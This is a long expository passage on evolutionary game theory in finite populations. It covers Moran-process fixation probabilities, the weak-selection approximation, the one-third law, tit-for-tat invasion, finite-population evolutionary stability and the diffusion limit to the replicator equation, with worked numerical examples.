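The gap between invasion and replacement can be very wide. Nowak and colleagues consider a game with d > b, so that D passes the infinite-population test for evolutionary stability, with c = 0 and an enormous a. In a large population a lone C has fitness 1 − w + wb, and each D has very nearly 1 − w + wd. The first change therefore produces a second C with probability

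(1 − w + wb)/(2 − 2w + wb + wd).

From then on the C individuals meet each other, earn a very large payoff and almost surely take over the population, so this expression is also the fixation probability. The probability is close to 1/2 for small w. It is 1/3 when w = 1, b = 1 and d = 2, even though each D has twice the fitness of the lone C.

Ordinary stable strategies can still resist replacement in large populations. For any fixed payoffs with d > b and any fixed w above zero, ρ goes to zero as N grows, so the example needs a larger a for each larger N. But the example shows that the sign of Δπ(1) is not enough to tell whether a resident population is safe. Nowak and colleagues therefore call D evolutionarily stable in a population of size N only if selection opposes both the invasion and the replacement of D by C. In the population of ten above, unconditional defection meets the first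 condition but not the second.

### Eight scenarios out of sixteen

For any game, population size and selection intensity there are four yes-or-no questions. Does selection favour C invading D, and D invading C? Does it favour C replacing D, and D replacing C? Leaving out exact ties, this gives sixteen combinations. Taylor and colleagues proved that only eight can occur:

| Single C fitter than D residents | Single D fitter than C residents | ρ_C above 1/N | ρ_D above 1/N | Selection |
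|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | no | favours C |
| no | yes | no | yes | favours D |
| yes | yes | yes | no | favours C and mutual invasion |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | favours change |
| yes | yes | no | yes | favours D and mutual invasion |
| no | no | yes | no | favours C, opposes mutual invasion |
| no | no | no | no | opposes change |
| no | no | no | yes | favours D, opposes mutual invasion |

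*Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (Souza, Ferreira and Neves, 2018) gives a short proof, which uses the fact that the payoff difference is linear in i and so changes sign at most once. Let P(k) be the product γ(1)γ(2)…γ(k). By the formula for ρ_C, ρ_C is above 1/N if the average of P(1), …, P(N − 1) is less than 1, and below 1/N if the average is greater than 1.

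If a single C can invade D but a single D cannot invade C, then Δπ is positive at i = 1 and at i = N − 1, and therefore everywhere in between. Every γ is then below 1, so every product is below 1 and ρ_C exceeds 1/N. For D, every ratio is above 1, so ρ_D is below 1/N. The two invasion conditions therefore determine whether each fixation probability is above or below 1/N, and only one combination is possible. The same holds with C and D exchanged.

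If each type can invade the other, γ is below 1 for small i and above 1 for large i, so P(k) starts below 1, falls and then rises. If any product exceeds 1, the last one must. If ρ_C is below 1/N, the products average more than 1, so at least one exceeds 1 and P(N − 1) > 1. The products calculated from D's side also start below 1, fall and then rise, and the last of them is 1/P(N − 1), which is below 1. All of them are therefore below 1, so ρ_D is above 1/N. This means ρ_C and ρ_D cannot both be below 1/N, which leaves three combinations.

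If neither type can invade the other, the products rise and then fall. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that ρ_C and ρ_D cannot both exceed 1/N. Three combinations again remain, so the total is 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8.

The conditions for invasion are simple inequalities in a, b, c, d and N, but Taylor and colleagues describe the conditions for replacement as too complex to solve for N. Even the condition ρ > 1/N for a given game is equivalent to a polynomial inequality whose degree grows with the population size. Weak selection became so important in this field because of this complexity.

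Souza and colleagues prove that for fixed payoffs and a fixed w, only five of the eight scenarios can occur once N is large enough. If neither type can invade the other, both fixation probabilities eventually drop below 1/N, and only "opposes change" remains possible. If each can invade the other, one type eventually has the advantage in replacement, and "favours change" no longer occurs.

### One game, several outcomes

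The same payoffs can lead to different scenarios at different population sizes. Taylor and colleagues give an example with a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2, d = 2 and w = 1. In an infinite population, C does better when its share is above 2/9, and D does better when C's share is below 2/9. In a finite population, selection favours C (ρ_C is above 1/N and ρ_D is below it) only at intermediate sizes. Taylor and colleagues give this range as N = 10 to 76, but evaluating their formula directly gives a slightly lower range, about 8 to 73. At N = 9, for example, ρ_C is 0.113 and 1/N is 0.111. Above this range, and just below it, both fixation probabilities are less than 1/N and selection opposes change. In a population of two, D has the advantage.

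Their game with a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3 and d = 1, which C dominates in an infinite population, goes through five of the eight scenarios as N grows. Up to N = 21, selection favours D in every respect. From N = 22, a single D can no longer invade a population of C. D loses its advantage in replacement at around N = 30, and C gains one at around N = 50. Because C's payoff advantage is small, the finite population agrees fully with the replicator equation only from N = 102, when a single C also has a higher fitness than the D individuals around it.

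### Why it can pay to harm others

With only two individuals, one of each type, C earns b and D earns c. The payoffs a and d never occur. The next change decides everything, so

ρ_C = (1 − w + wb) / (2 − 2w + wb + wc),

which exceeds 1/2 exactly when b > c. Taylor and colleagues call a type with b > c spiteful, and prove that it has the advantage in every population below some threshold size. The threshold may be infinite, as it is when a > c and b > d also hold, and then the type is favoured at every N.

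A type that harms others at its own expense makes the mechanism visible. Let it pay 1 in every meeting to take 3 away from its partner, while the other type does nothing. This is the donation game with g = −3 and h = 1, and the payoff difference becomes

Δπ = −1 + 3/(N − 1).

The harmful type loses 1 in every meeting. But it never harms itself, so it has one fewer harmful partner than the others have, which gives it a relative advantage of 3/(N − 1) on average. After subtracting its own loss, the harmful type is ahead by 2 in a population of two, although both individuals have lower payoffs than they would without the harm. In a population of three it is ahead by 0.5. With w = 0.1, its fixation probability is 0.571 for N = 2 and 0.357 for N = 3, compared with neutral values of 1/2 and 1/3. In a population of four the two effects cancel and the process is neutral, and in any larger population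 harming others is a disadvantage. The harmful type inflicts the same loss on each competitor at every N, but a larger population has more competitors to harm, and its own losses from harming them all soon exceed its gain in relative standing.

If harming or helping costs nothing, the effect does not wear off. Suppose that everyone earns 3 from meeting a C and 1 from meeting a D, so that a = c = 3 and b = d = 1. In an infinite population the types tie. In a finite one with w = 1, summing payoffs over all meetings, a C has N + 2i − 3 and a D has N + 2i − 1, because each D has one more C partner. The ratios are

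γ(i) = (N + 2i − 1)/(N + 2i − 3),

and when they are multiplied together, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves P(k) = (N − 1 + 2k)/(N − 1). Adding these up gives 2N for the denominator of ρ, so a single C takes over with probability 1/(2N). A single D takes over with probability 3/(2N). Taylor and colleagues point out that these proportions hold at every population size. The payoff gap shrinks like 1/N, but a mutant has to pass through N − 1 states to take over, and the small disadvantages in those states add up to the same total whatever the size of the population.

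## 2004 to 2007: the weak-selection derivation and the one-third law

The condition ρ > 1/N is hard to solve because ρ contains products of up to N − 1 fractions, each with payoffs in both the numerator and the denominator. When w is small, each fraction is close to 1, so their product is approximately 1 plus the sum of their differences from 1. Nowak and colleagues used this approximation to turn the condition into an inequality that is linear in the four payoffs. Traulsen and Hauert later wrote out the steps, which need only elementary algebra.

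### From a product to a sum

The exact fixation probability of a single C is

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} γ(1)γ(2)…γ(k)), with γ(i) = [1 − w + wπ_D(i)] / [1 − w + wπ_C(i)].

The numerator of γ(i) equals the denominator minus wΔπ(i), so

γ(i) = 1 − wΔπ(i) / [1 − w + wπ_C(i)].

This is still exact. The remaining denominator is C's fitness, which goes to 1 as w goes to zero. Keeping only terms up to the first power of w leaves

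γ(i) ≈ 1 − wΔπ(i).

Multiplying two such factors gives

[1 − wΔπ(1)][1 − wΔπ(2)] = 1 − w[Δπ(1) + Δπ(2)] + w²Δπ(1)Δπ(2).

The last term contains w² and drops out. The same happens with k factors, where every cross term contains at least w², so the product becomes a sum:

γ(1)γ(2)…γ(k) ≈ 1 − w[Δπ(1) + Δπ(2) + … + Δπ(k)].

The payoff difference is a straight line in the number of C individuals, Δπ(j) = uj + v, with

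(N − 1)u = a − b − c + d and (N − 1)v = N(b − d) − (a − d).

Since 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2, adding up the first k payoff differences gives

uk(k + 1)/2 + vk = (u/2)k² + (u/2 + v)k.

The formula for ρ needs the sum of this expression over all k from 1 to N − 1. The sums of k and k² over that range are N(N − 1)/2 and N(N − 1)(2N − 1)/6, so the total is

uN(N − 1)(2N − 1)/12 + (u/2 + v)N(N − 1)/2 = N(N − 1)[(N + 1)u + 3v]/6.

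The denominator of ρ also contains N ones, the leading 1 and one from each of the N − 1 products. Therefore

ρ ≈ 1 / (N − wN(N − 1)[(N + 1)u + 3v]/6).

Finally, 1/(1 − x) is close to 1 + x for small x, which gives

ρ ≈ 1/N + w(N − 1)[(N + 1)u + 3v]/(6N).

The neutral value 1/N now stands alone, and the game adds a correction proportional to w. The same steps work from any starting number i of C individuals and give

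φ(i) ≈ i/N + wi(N − i)[(N + i)u + 3v]/(6N).

### What the approximation drops

The donation game with three individuals, g = 3, h = 1 and w = 0.1 shows how much error each simplification introduces. The exact ratios are γ(1) = 1.3125 and γ(2) = 1.263. Setting C's fitness to 1 makes both 1.25, because Δπ is −2.5 in both states. The exact product of the two ratios is 1.658, and the sum that replaces it is 1.5. The denominator of ρ is then 1 + 1.25 + 1.5 = 3.75 instead of 3.970, which would give ρ = 0.267. The last step replaces 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 with 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which lowers ρ to 0.25. The exact value is 0.252, but the close agreement is partly luck, because the last step offsets the earlier overestimate.

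Setting C's fitness to 1 is a good approximation when w times the payoffs is small. Dropping the cross terms also requires the accumulated sum of wΔπ to be small, because the longest product has N − 1 factors and their small deviations from 1 add up. For payoffs of around 1, Nw must therefore be well below 1, which is the condition Wu and colleagues give for the formula.

With larger payoffs the requirement is stricter. In the ten-round game between tit-for-tat and unconditional defection, payoffs go up to 30. For N = 10 and w = 0.1, the first-order formula gives tit-for-tat a fixation probability of 0.262, while the exact value is 0.152. Both are above the neutral value of 0.1, so the formula is right that selection favors tit-for-tat, but it overestimates the fixation probability by about 70%.

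Nowak and colleagues stop one step earlier and write the result as

Under weak selection, the fixation probability ρ of a single A player among N − 1 B players satisfies Nρ ≈ 1 / [1 − (αN − β)w/6], where w is the intensity of selection, α = a + 2b − c − 2d and β = 2a + b + c − 4d. An A player receives payoff a against A and b against B, and a B player receives c against A and d against B.

This is the same approximation, because (N − 1)[(N + 1)u + 3v] equals αN − β. The two versions agree to first order in w, so a large gap between them is a sign that w is too large for either to be accurate. In the ten-round example, αN − β is 97, and this version gives a negative probability.

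The expansion also works for more than two types. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection* (2026) derives the first-order deviation from neutral drift for three types, each of which becomes fitter as its own share grows. The formula agrees closely with averages over a million simulated runs for selection coefficients between 0.002 and 0.006.

### Why only payoff differences survive

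The first-order formula depends on the payoffs only through u and v, which consist of differences, so adding the same number to a, b, c and d does not change it. The exact ratio γ(i) = 1 − wΔπ(i)/f_C(i) shows why. The level of the payoffs enters only through C's fitness f_C, which differs from 1 by an amount of order w. Because f_C divides a term that is already of order w, the level changes γ only at order w².

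Reproduction depends on the size of the payoff gap relative to total fitness. Under weak selection, nearly all of total fitness is background fitness, which is the same for everyone. Suppose w = 0.0001, C earns 5 and D earns 3. Their fitnesses are 1.0004 and 1.0002, so C's advantage is 0.020%. If they earn 105 and 103 instead, their fitnesses are 1.0104 and 1.0102, and the advantage is still 0.020% to three decimal places.

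The identity from the previous section leads to the same conclusion: with fitness 1 + wπ, raising every payoff by K replaces w with w/(1 + wK). The replacement is also exact for fitness 1 − w + wπ, since dividing 1 − w + w(π + K) by 1 + wK gives 1 − w̃ + w̃π with w̃ = w/(1 + wK). For small w,

w/(1 + wK) = w − Kw² + …,

so K first appears together with w². Raising all payoffs by 10 in the three-individual donation game at w = 0.1 therefore has exactly the same effect as halving w to 0.05. The first-order formula at w = 0.05 gives 0.292, which is also the exact value to three decimals.

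The identity also shows that the approximation can be inaccurate when K is large. If K is 1,000, even w = 0.001 is not weak enough, because the shift halves it. Wu and colleagues find the same pattern in the general expansion, where the payoffs themselves first appear in the w² term.

In a finite population three differences are involved, because

(N − 1)Δπ(i) = i(a − c) + (N − i)(b − d) − (a − d).

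The terms a − c and b − d are the differences between the two types' payoffs against the same partner. The term a − d arises because individuals do not play against themselves. It does not grow with i or N, so it has little effect in a large population.

### The donation game to first order

In the donation game u = 0 and v = −h − g/(N − 1), so the formula becomes

ρ ≈ 1/N − w[(N − 1)h + g]/(2N).

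When the cost h and the benefit g are both positive, a single cooperator's fixation probability is below 1/N for every population size, so weak selection always disfavors cooperators. A larger benefit lowers the probability further, because a defector has one more cooperator among its possible partners than a cooperator does, and that extra partner is then worth more.

The formula also reproduces the case in which harming others is advantageous. With g = −3 and h = 1, the bracket is N − 4, which is negative for two or three individuals, zero for four and positive for any larger number, as in the exact model.

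For g = 3 and h = 1 the first-order and exact values compare as follows:

| N | w | First-order ρ | Exact ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.252 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0049 | 0.0057 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | −0.0040 | below 0.000001 |

The correction as a share of 1/N is w[(N − 1)h + g]/2. Its magnitude is about 0.05 for N = 100 and w = 0.001, where the formula works well, and about 5 for N = 1,000 and w = 0.01, where the formula gives a negative probability. Whether a given w is small enough for the formula to work therefore depends on N.

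### The one-third law

Selection favours C replacing D when ρ is above 1/N. To first order in w, this means that (N + 1)u + 3v is positive. Multiplying by N − 1 and inserting u and v gives

(N + 1)(a − b − c + d) + 3(Nb − Nd − a + d) > 0.

The payoff a appears N + 1 − 3 = N − 2 times and b appears 3N − (N + 1) = 2N − 1 times. Collecting c and d in the same way and moving them to the right gives the theorem of Nowak and colleagues:

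a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

For N = 2 the condition reduces to b > c, which is the exact result. It contains neither w nor the background fitness, so it can be checked in one line, whereas the same question previously led to a polynomial of growing degree.

In a large population the terms without N become negligible, and dividing by N leaves

a + 2b > c + 2d.

Dividing both sides of a + 2b > c + 2d by 3 gives (a + 2b)/3 and (c + 2d)/3, the average payoffs of C and D in an infinite population that is one third C. Under weak selection in a large population, a single C is therefore more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if C earns more than D when C makes up one third of the population, a result known as the one-third law.

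The law is easiest to picture when each type is the better reply to itself, so that a > c and d > b. The replicator equation then has an unstable rest point

x* = (d − b)/[(a − c) + (d − b)],

below which C dies out. The inequality a + 2b > c + 2d says that a − c is more than twice d − b, and this makes the fraction smaller than 1/3. C is therefore favoured if the barrier that it has to cross is below one third, although selection works against it all the way up to the barrier.

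If the two types coexist, the payoff difference falls as C becomes more common, so C earns more at a share of one third if the stable rest point is above 1/3. Traulsen and Hauert state the threshold in words as two thirds for this case, but their own inequality gives one third. Taylor and colleagues give a game that confirms this, with a = 1.9, b = 1.1, c = 2 and d = 1. The rest point is 1/2, and a + 2b = 4.1 exceeds c + 2d = 4, so weak selection favours C in a large enough population, here N of 30 or more because β/α = 29.

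There is also an exact version for any N. The expression (N + 1)u + 3v is three times Δπ evaluated at i = (N + 1)/3, so the first-order formula is

ρ ≈ 1/N + w(N − 1)/(2N) × Δπ((N + 1)/3).

The sign of the payoff difference at this state decides whether weak selection favours C, even if (N + 1)/3 is not a whole number. If the population starts with i C players, the decisive state is (N + i)/3. This is N/2 when half the population starts as C, and (2N − 1)/3, or close to two thirds of N, when it starts with a single D.

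To compare the two mutants directly, take the ratio of their fixation probabilities:

ρ_D/ρ_C = γ(1)γ(2)…γ(N − 1) ≈ 1 − w(N − 1)Δπ(N/2).

So ρ_C is larger than ρ_D if C earns more when half the population is C, which in a large population means a + b > c + d. Economists call such a strategy *risk-dominant*: it is the better choice for a player who thinks both moves of the partner equally likely. For games in which each type is the better reply to itself, Traulsen and Hauert list four cases in large populations:

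| Position of the barrier x* | ρ_C | ρ_D | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | above 1/N | below 1/N | ρ_C |
| between 1/3 and 1/2 | below 1/N | below 1/N | ρ_C |
| between 1/2 and 2/3 | below 1/N | below 1/N | ρ_D |
| above 2/3 | below 1/N | above 1/N | ρ_D |

In the two middle cases, selection favors whichever type is already established. Risk dominance alone does not make C more likely than a neutral mutant to take over the population.

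### Where the number comes from

The derivation produces one third through the sums of k and k², which explains little. Changing the order in which the payoff differences are added makes it clearer. For N = 4 the double sum in the denominator of ρ is

Δπ(1) + [Δπ(1) + Δπ(2)] + [Δπ(1) + Δπ(2) + Δπ(3)] = 3Δπ(1) + 2Δπ(2) + Δπ(3).

In general Δπ(i) appears in every product from k = i to k = N − 1, which is N − i times. Hence

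ρ ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) Σ_{i=1}^{N−1} (N − i)Δπ(i).

Each state's payoff difference is weighted by the number of D individuals in that state. The weights fall linearly from N − 1, when there is one C individual, to 1, when there is one D individual left. The weighted average of i is therefore (N + 1)/3, about a third of the way along, just as the centre of gravity of a right-angled triangle lies a third of the way along its base from the right angle. Since Δπ is linear in i, its weighted average equals its value at this average i, which gives the one-third law.

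Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explained the weights by counting how often a population visits each state during an invasion attempt, from the first C to either extinction or takeover.

Under neutral drift, a population that starts with one C spends N/i steps in state i on average. Most of these steps don't matter, because a D replaces another D or a C replaces another C. The number of C changes with probability 2i(N − i)/N² per step. Multiplying the two gives the average number of steps that count:

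(N/i) × 2i(N − i)/N² = 2(N − i)/N.

In a population of ten, the expected number of changes from a state is 1.8 with one C individual, 1.6 with two, and so on down to 0.2 with nine. The same result comes from multiplying the probability that the population ever reaches state i, which is 1/i, by the average number of times it then leaves that state, which is 2i(N − i)/N. The factor i cancels, leaving 2(N − i)/N, which is proportional to the number of D individuals.

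The next step is to count meetings. With i individuals of type C, a C meets i − 1 others of its own kind and N − i of type D. Adding these up over all states, with the visits as weights, Ohtsuki and colleagues obtained the following totals for each type:

| | Meetings with C | Meetings with D |
|---|---|---|
| C | (N − 1)(N − 2)/3 | (N − 1)(2N − 1)/3 |
| D | (N − 1)(N + 1)/3 | (N − 1)(2N − 4)/3 |

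Apart from the common factor (N − 1)/3, these are the coefficients of a, b, c and d in the 2004 theorem. Over an average invasion attempt in a large population, both types meet D twice as often as they meet C. A C player therefore earns (a + 2b)/3 on average and a D player earns (c + 2d)/3, and weak selection favours C if the first amount is larger.

The numbers of visits under neutral drift give ρ correctly to first order in w, even though the game is not neutral. The game changes the number of visits by an amount of order w, and each visit contributes to ρ through a payoff difference that is already multiplied by w, so the change in visits affects ρ only at order w².

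The two-to-one ratio is an average over all invasion attempts, and few individual attempts have a ratio close to it. Half of all neutral mutants disappear at the first change in the number of C players, having met only D players. Most meetings between C players occur in the minority of attempts that last long enough for C to become common.

*Finite populations with frequency-dependent selection* (2012) proves the law in two more ways, by tracing individuals' ancestry back in time. The law also holds for other models of reproduction, including the Wright–Fisher process.

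The weights also apply when payoffs are not linear in the share x of type C, for instance because a benefit appears only once enough individuals cooperate. Ohtsuki and colleagues replace the sum with an integral over x. In a large population, C is favoured if the integral of (1 − x)Δπ(x) from 0 to 1 is positive. The factor 1 − x is again the share of D, and w times the integrand is the growth rate per C individual in the replicator equation.

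Suppose that C earns 1 less than D when its share is below some threshold t, and 1 more when it is above. The integral is then (1 − t)²/2 − (t − t²/2), which is positive only if t is below 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. At t = 0.3, C would satisfy the one-third law and still be less likely to reach fixation than a neutral mutant. The one-third threshold is specific to pairwise games, whose average payoffs are linear in x.

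Ohtsuki and colleagues suggest a practical use for the one-third law. Estimating a fixation probability directly would mean repeating an evolutionary experiment about as many times as there are individuals in the population. Measuring which type grows faster when mutants make up one third of the population requires only one large population. This measurement shows whether selection favors the mutant's fixation, provided that selection is weak, payoffs are close to linear, and population size is constant. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) simulates growing populations and finds that stronger selection can raise a mutant's fixation probability even if the barrier is at one third or above.

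### Tit-for-tat with four rounds

Nowak and colleagues applied the law to the problem that motivated their paper, how a single reciprocator could get started among defectors. C is tit-for-tat, and D always defects. The payoffs per round are the same as before: R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection, T = 5 for a lone defector and S = 0 for its partner. Over n rounds this gives

a = Rn, b = S + P(n − 1), c = T + P(n − 1), d = Pn.

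With four rounds, a = 12, b = 3, c = 8 and d = 4. The barrier is x* = 1/(12 − 3 − 8 + 4) = 1/5, which is below one third, so weak selection favours tit-for-tat in a large population. Equivalently, a + 2b = 12 + 6 = 18 exceeds c + 2d = 8 + 8 = 16.

In the exact inequality, α = 2 and β = 2 × 12 + 3 + 8 − 4 × 4 = 19, so N must exceed 19/2. The smallest sufficient population is therefore ten.

For N = 20 and w = 0.01 the formula gives

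ρ ≈ 1/20 + 0.01 × (2 × 20 − 19)/(6 × 20) = 0.05 + 0.00175 = 0.05175.

The decisive state, (N + 1)/3, is i = 7. The payoff difference is Δπ(i) = (5i − 28)/19, so tit-for-tat earns less than defection with five or fewer tit-for-tat players and more with six or more. With seven, it earns 7/19, or about 0.37, more than defection. The exact fixation probability is 0.0515, so the formula overstates the gain over the neutral value by about 18%.

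The gain is small because w is small. Telling 0.0515 from 0.05 at two standard errors would take more than 80,000 simulated invasions. A single defector among nineteen tit-for-tat players takes over with probability 0.042, so a single tit-for-tat player among nineteen defectors is about 1.2 times as likely to take over. Nowak and colleagues stress that this advantage needs no other mechanism, such as several reciprocators arriving together or living in clusters. That is correct, but about 19 of every 20 such mutants would still disappear.

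The number of rounds matters a great deal. Inserting the payoffs in the theorem gives the condition

n(R − P)(N − 2) > T(N + 1) − S(2N − 1) + P(N − 2),

which with these numbers becomes N > (4n + 3)/(2n − 6) for n above 3. The barrier is x* = 1/(2n − 3).

| Rounds n | Barrier x* | Smallest population in which weak selection favours tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | none |
| 4 | 1/5 | 10 |
| 5 | 1/7 | 6 |
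| 6 | 1/9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1/17 | 4 |
| 11 | 1/19 | 3 |

With three rounds, the barrier is exactly one third, and tit-for-tat narrowly fails the condition in every population. In a population of two, it fails however long the game, because a lone tit-for-tat player always earns less than its only competitor. The entry for ten rounds matches the exact calculation at w = 0.1, where four is the smallest population in which tit-for-tat's fixation probability exceeds the neutral value.

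The table gives only minimum population sizes because its results hold in the limit of weak selection at each N. At any fixed w, a sufficiently large population of defectors resists tit-for-tat, since Nw is no longer small. Nowak and colleagues found that selection favours tit-for-tat in such populations only if w is below a threshold.

### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

Nowak and colleagues define D as evolutionarily stable in a population of size N (ESS_N) if selection opposes both the invasion and the replacement of D by C. Under weak selection, both conditions become simple inequalities.

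For the invasion part, Δπ(1) = u + v has to be negative. Writing out u + v gives the inequality

b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2),

which holds or fails regardless of w. Under weak selection the replacement part is the theorem with the inequality reversed:

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

If there are more than two strategies, the resident has to pass both tests against each of the others in turn.

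In a population of two, both conditions reduce to b < c. In a large population, they become b < d and, for a game with a barrier, x* > 1/3. Apart from ties, a strategy that passes the new test in a large population therefore also passes the classical one, but some strategies pass only the classical test.

In the four-round game, unconditional defection and tit-for-tat are both stable in the classical sense, but their stability in a finite population depends on its size. Unconditional defection always passes the invasion test, because 3(N − 1) is less than 8 + 4(N − 2), but it fails the replacement test from N = 10 on. Exchanging the roles of the two strategies shows that tit-for-tat passes the invasion test from N = 4 and the replacement test from N = 5. So only defection is stable in populations of two to four, both are stable from five to nine, and only tit-for-tat is stable from ten upwards.

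In small populations, the classical and new definitions of evolutionary stability can give opposite answers. Nowak and colleagues give a game in which D dominates C, so only D is stable in an infinite population. In populations of up to 17, however, only C is stable. Both are stable from 18 to 21, and only D is stable from 22 on. The definitions disagree because harming competitors is an advantage when there are few of them, and the classical definition, which assumes an infinite population, omits this effect.

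The classical ESS conditions involve only the payoffs, while ESS_N also depends on N and, outside weak selection, on w. Molina and Earn add that it depends on the selection process, the rule that turns fitness differences into births and deaths, because that rule affects fixation probabilities. Under weak selection, whether a strategy is an ESS_N can also depend on very small differences in fixation probability. In the four-round game with 20 individuals and w = 0.01, defection is not an ESS_N because a tit-for-tat mutant fixes with probability 5.15%, compared with 5% for a neutral mutant.

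## 2005 to 2026: large populations and the replicator equation

The first-order formula for ρ requires Nw to be small, so it fails in a large population under any fixed selection intensity. The replicator equation should apply to large populations, but its connection to individual births and deaths was unclear when Nowak and colleagues published their results. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, derived the equation from the Moran process by treating the share of C as a continuous quantity. Their method also gives a fixation formula that holds for both small and large Nw, as long as w is small.

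### From single steps to a moving distribution

Let x = i/N be the share of C, and let f̄ = x·f_C + (1 − x)f_D be the mean fitness. The transition probabilities of the Moran process then become

T⁺ = x(1 − x)f_C/f̄ and T⁻ = x(1 − x)f_D/f̄.

In a single step the number of C individuals changes on average by T⁺ − T⁻, or

A(x) = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)/f̄.

The share x changes by 1/N of this per step, so over a generation of N steps it changes by about A(x). Chance adds a spread around this average. Each change in x has size 1/N and occurs with probability T⁺ + T⁻, so the variance that builds up over N steps is about

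B(x) = (T⁺ + T⁻)/N = x(1 − x)(f_C + f_D)/(N·f̄).

To follow the whole range of possible outcomes, write P_τ(i) for the probability that the population is in state i after τ steps. The population can enter state i from either neighbouring state and can leave it in either direction, so

P_{τ+1}(i) − P_τ(i) = P_τ(i − 1)T⁺(i − 1) + P_τ(i + 1)T⁻(i + 1) − P_τ(i)[T⁺(i) + T⁻(i)].

In a large population, neighbouring states have nearly the same probabilities, and each term on the right can be expanded in powers of 1/N. Traulsen and Hauert write out the expansion. The terms without 1/N cancel, the terms in 1/N combine into A(x), and the terms in 1/N² combine into B(x). With time t in generations and p(x, t) as the probability density of the share x, the result is

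∂p/∂t = −∂(Ap)/∂x + ½ ∂²(Bp)/∂x².

This is a Fokker–Planck equation, the standard description of a quantity that tends to move in one direction but also fluctuates randomly. The term with A shifts the distribution and the term with B widens it. Physicists call the shift "drift", but biologists use that word for the random fluctuations.

In a single population, the share x follows a jagged path with average slope A(x) and random fluctuations of variance B(x) per generation. Both are zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so a population that has lost one type can't regain it. Traulsen and colleagues point out that in models with noise of constant strength, the noise can push the share below 0 or above 1.

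Weak selection simplifies both terms. The difference f_C − f_D is exactly wΔπ, and f̄ differs from 1 only by an amount of order w. To first order,

A(x) ≈ wx(1 − x)Δπ.

In B(x), the payoffs change (f_C + f_D)/f̄ only by an amount of order w, so the leading term is the neutral one:

B(x) ≈ 2x(1 − x)/N.

The game therefore affects the average direction of change, while the noise is the same as under neutral drift.

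In the donation game with g = 3, h = 1 and w = 0.1, if 30% of the population cooperates, the share of cooperators falls by an average of 2.2 percentage points per generation, ignoring the small self-encounter term. The weak-selection formula gives 2.1. In a population of 100, the standard deviation of the change is 6.4 points, so the share often rises from one generation to the next. In a population of 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.64 points, and the share rarely rises.

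### The replicator equation as a limit

When N grows at a fixed w, the random fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Only the average change remains:

dx/dt = wx(1 − x)Δπ / (1 − w + wπ̄),

where π̄ is the average payoff in the population. This is the adjusted replicator equation, which Maynard Smith had introduced in 1982. Under weak selection the denominator is close to 1, which leaves

dx/dt = wx(1 − x)Δπ,

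the standard replicator equation multiplied by w. The selection intensity sets only the speed. In the donation game with h = 1, the fall from 90% cooperators to under 6% lasts five units of time in the replicator equation and 500 generations in a very large Moran population with w = 0.01.

Dividing by mean fitness matters when selection is strong. Traulsen and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma with a = 1, b = 0, c = 1.5, d = 0.5 and w = 0.9, starting from 10% defectors. Mean fitness falls from about 0.96 to 0.55 as defectors take over, so the same payoff gap has a larger effect on relative fitness. Under the adjusted equation, defectors reach 90% after 7.6 generations, compared with 9.8 if mean fitness stayed at 1. Averaged over a million runs, the simulated share of defectors differed from the deterministic curve by an amount proportional to 1/N.

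For one population, dividing by mean fitness changes the speed of change but not its direction or the rest points. With two interacting populations it can change the outcome, because each population has its own mean fitness. Traulsen and colleagues studied the Battle of the Sexes, a game from Richard Dawkins in which males are faithful or philandering and females are coy or fast. No combination is stable, since each choice by one sex makes a different choice better for the other. Under the standard replicator equation, the shares circle forever around an even mixture. Under the adjusted equation, they spiral into it. In a finite population, the Moran process approaches the mixture only above a critical population size, which falls as w rises. Below that size, the shares spiral outwards until one type is lost. The inward pull comes entirely from dividing by mean fitness, so it is of order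 w² and does not appear in a first-order calculation.

### Fixation from any starting share

The continuous approximation also gives the probability φ(x) that C takes over from a share x. This probability must equal its own average after one more step. Expanding that condition in 1/N gives

A(x)φ′(x) + ½B(x)φ″(x) = 0,

so φ″/φ′ = −2A/B. The factors x(1 − x) and f̄ cancel, and under weak selection 2A/B is simply NwΔπ. Integrating twice, with φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1, yields

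φ(x) = S(x)/S(1), where S(x) = ∫₀ˣ exp[−Nw ∫₀ʸ Δπ(z) dz] dy.

This is the continuous form of the exact formula, with the inner integral replacing the product of the ratios γ and the outer integral replacing the sum over k. Apart from self-encounter terms of order 1/N in Δπ, population size and selection intensity enter only through their product Nw.

In a large population playing the donation game, Δπ = −h, and the integrals can be solved:

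φ(x) = (e^{Nwhx} − 1)/(e^{Nwh} − 1).

When half the population starts as cooperators, this equals 1/(1 + e^{Nwh/2}). With h = 1, cooperators take over with probability 0.49 if Nw = 0.1, 0.38 if Nw = 1 and 0.007 if Nw = 10. Their chance is therefore almost the same in a population of 100 with w = 0.1 as in a population of 10,000 with w = 0.001. The formula also works where the first-order one broke down. For a single cooperator with N = 1,000 and w = 0.01, the first-order formula gave −0.0040, and this one gives about one in two million.

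Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof (2006) show in *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* that expanding the exponential for small Nw recovers the first-order formula for φ. They find this agreement remarkable because the continuous approximation assumes large N.

The approximation still requires selection to be fairly weak. Chalub and Souza put its error at order Nw² when fitness is 1 plus w times the payoff. With w = 0.01, Nw² is 0.1 for N = 1,000 but 10 for N = 100,000, where the formula is no longer reliable. The error is much smaller if fitness is an exponential function of payoff, because the ratio of the two fitnesses is then exactly e^{wΔπ} and no second-order terms accumulate over the N states.

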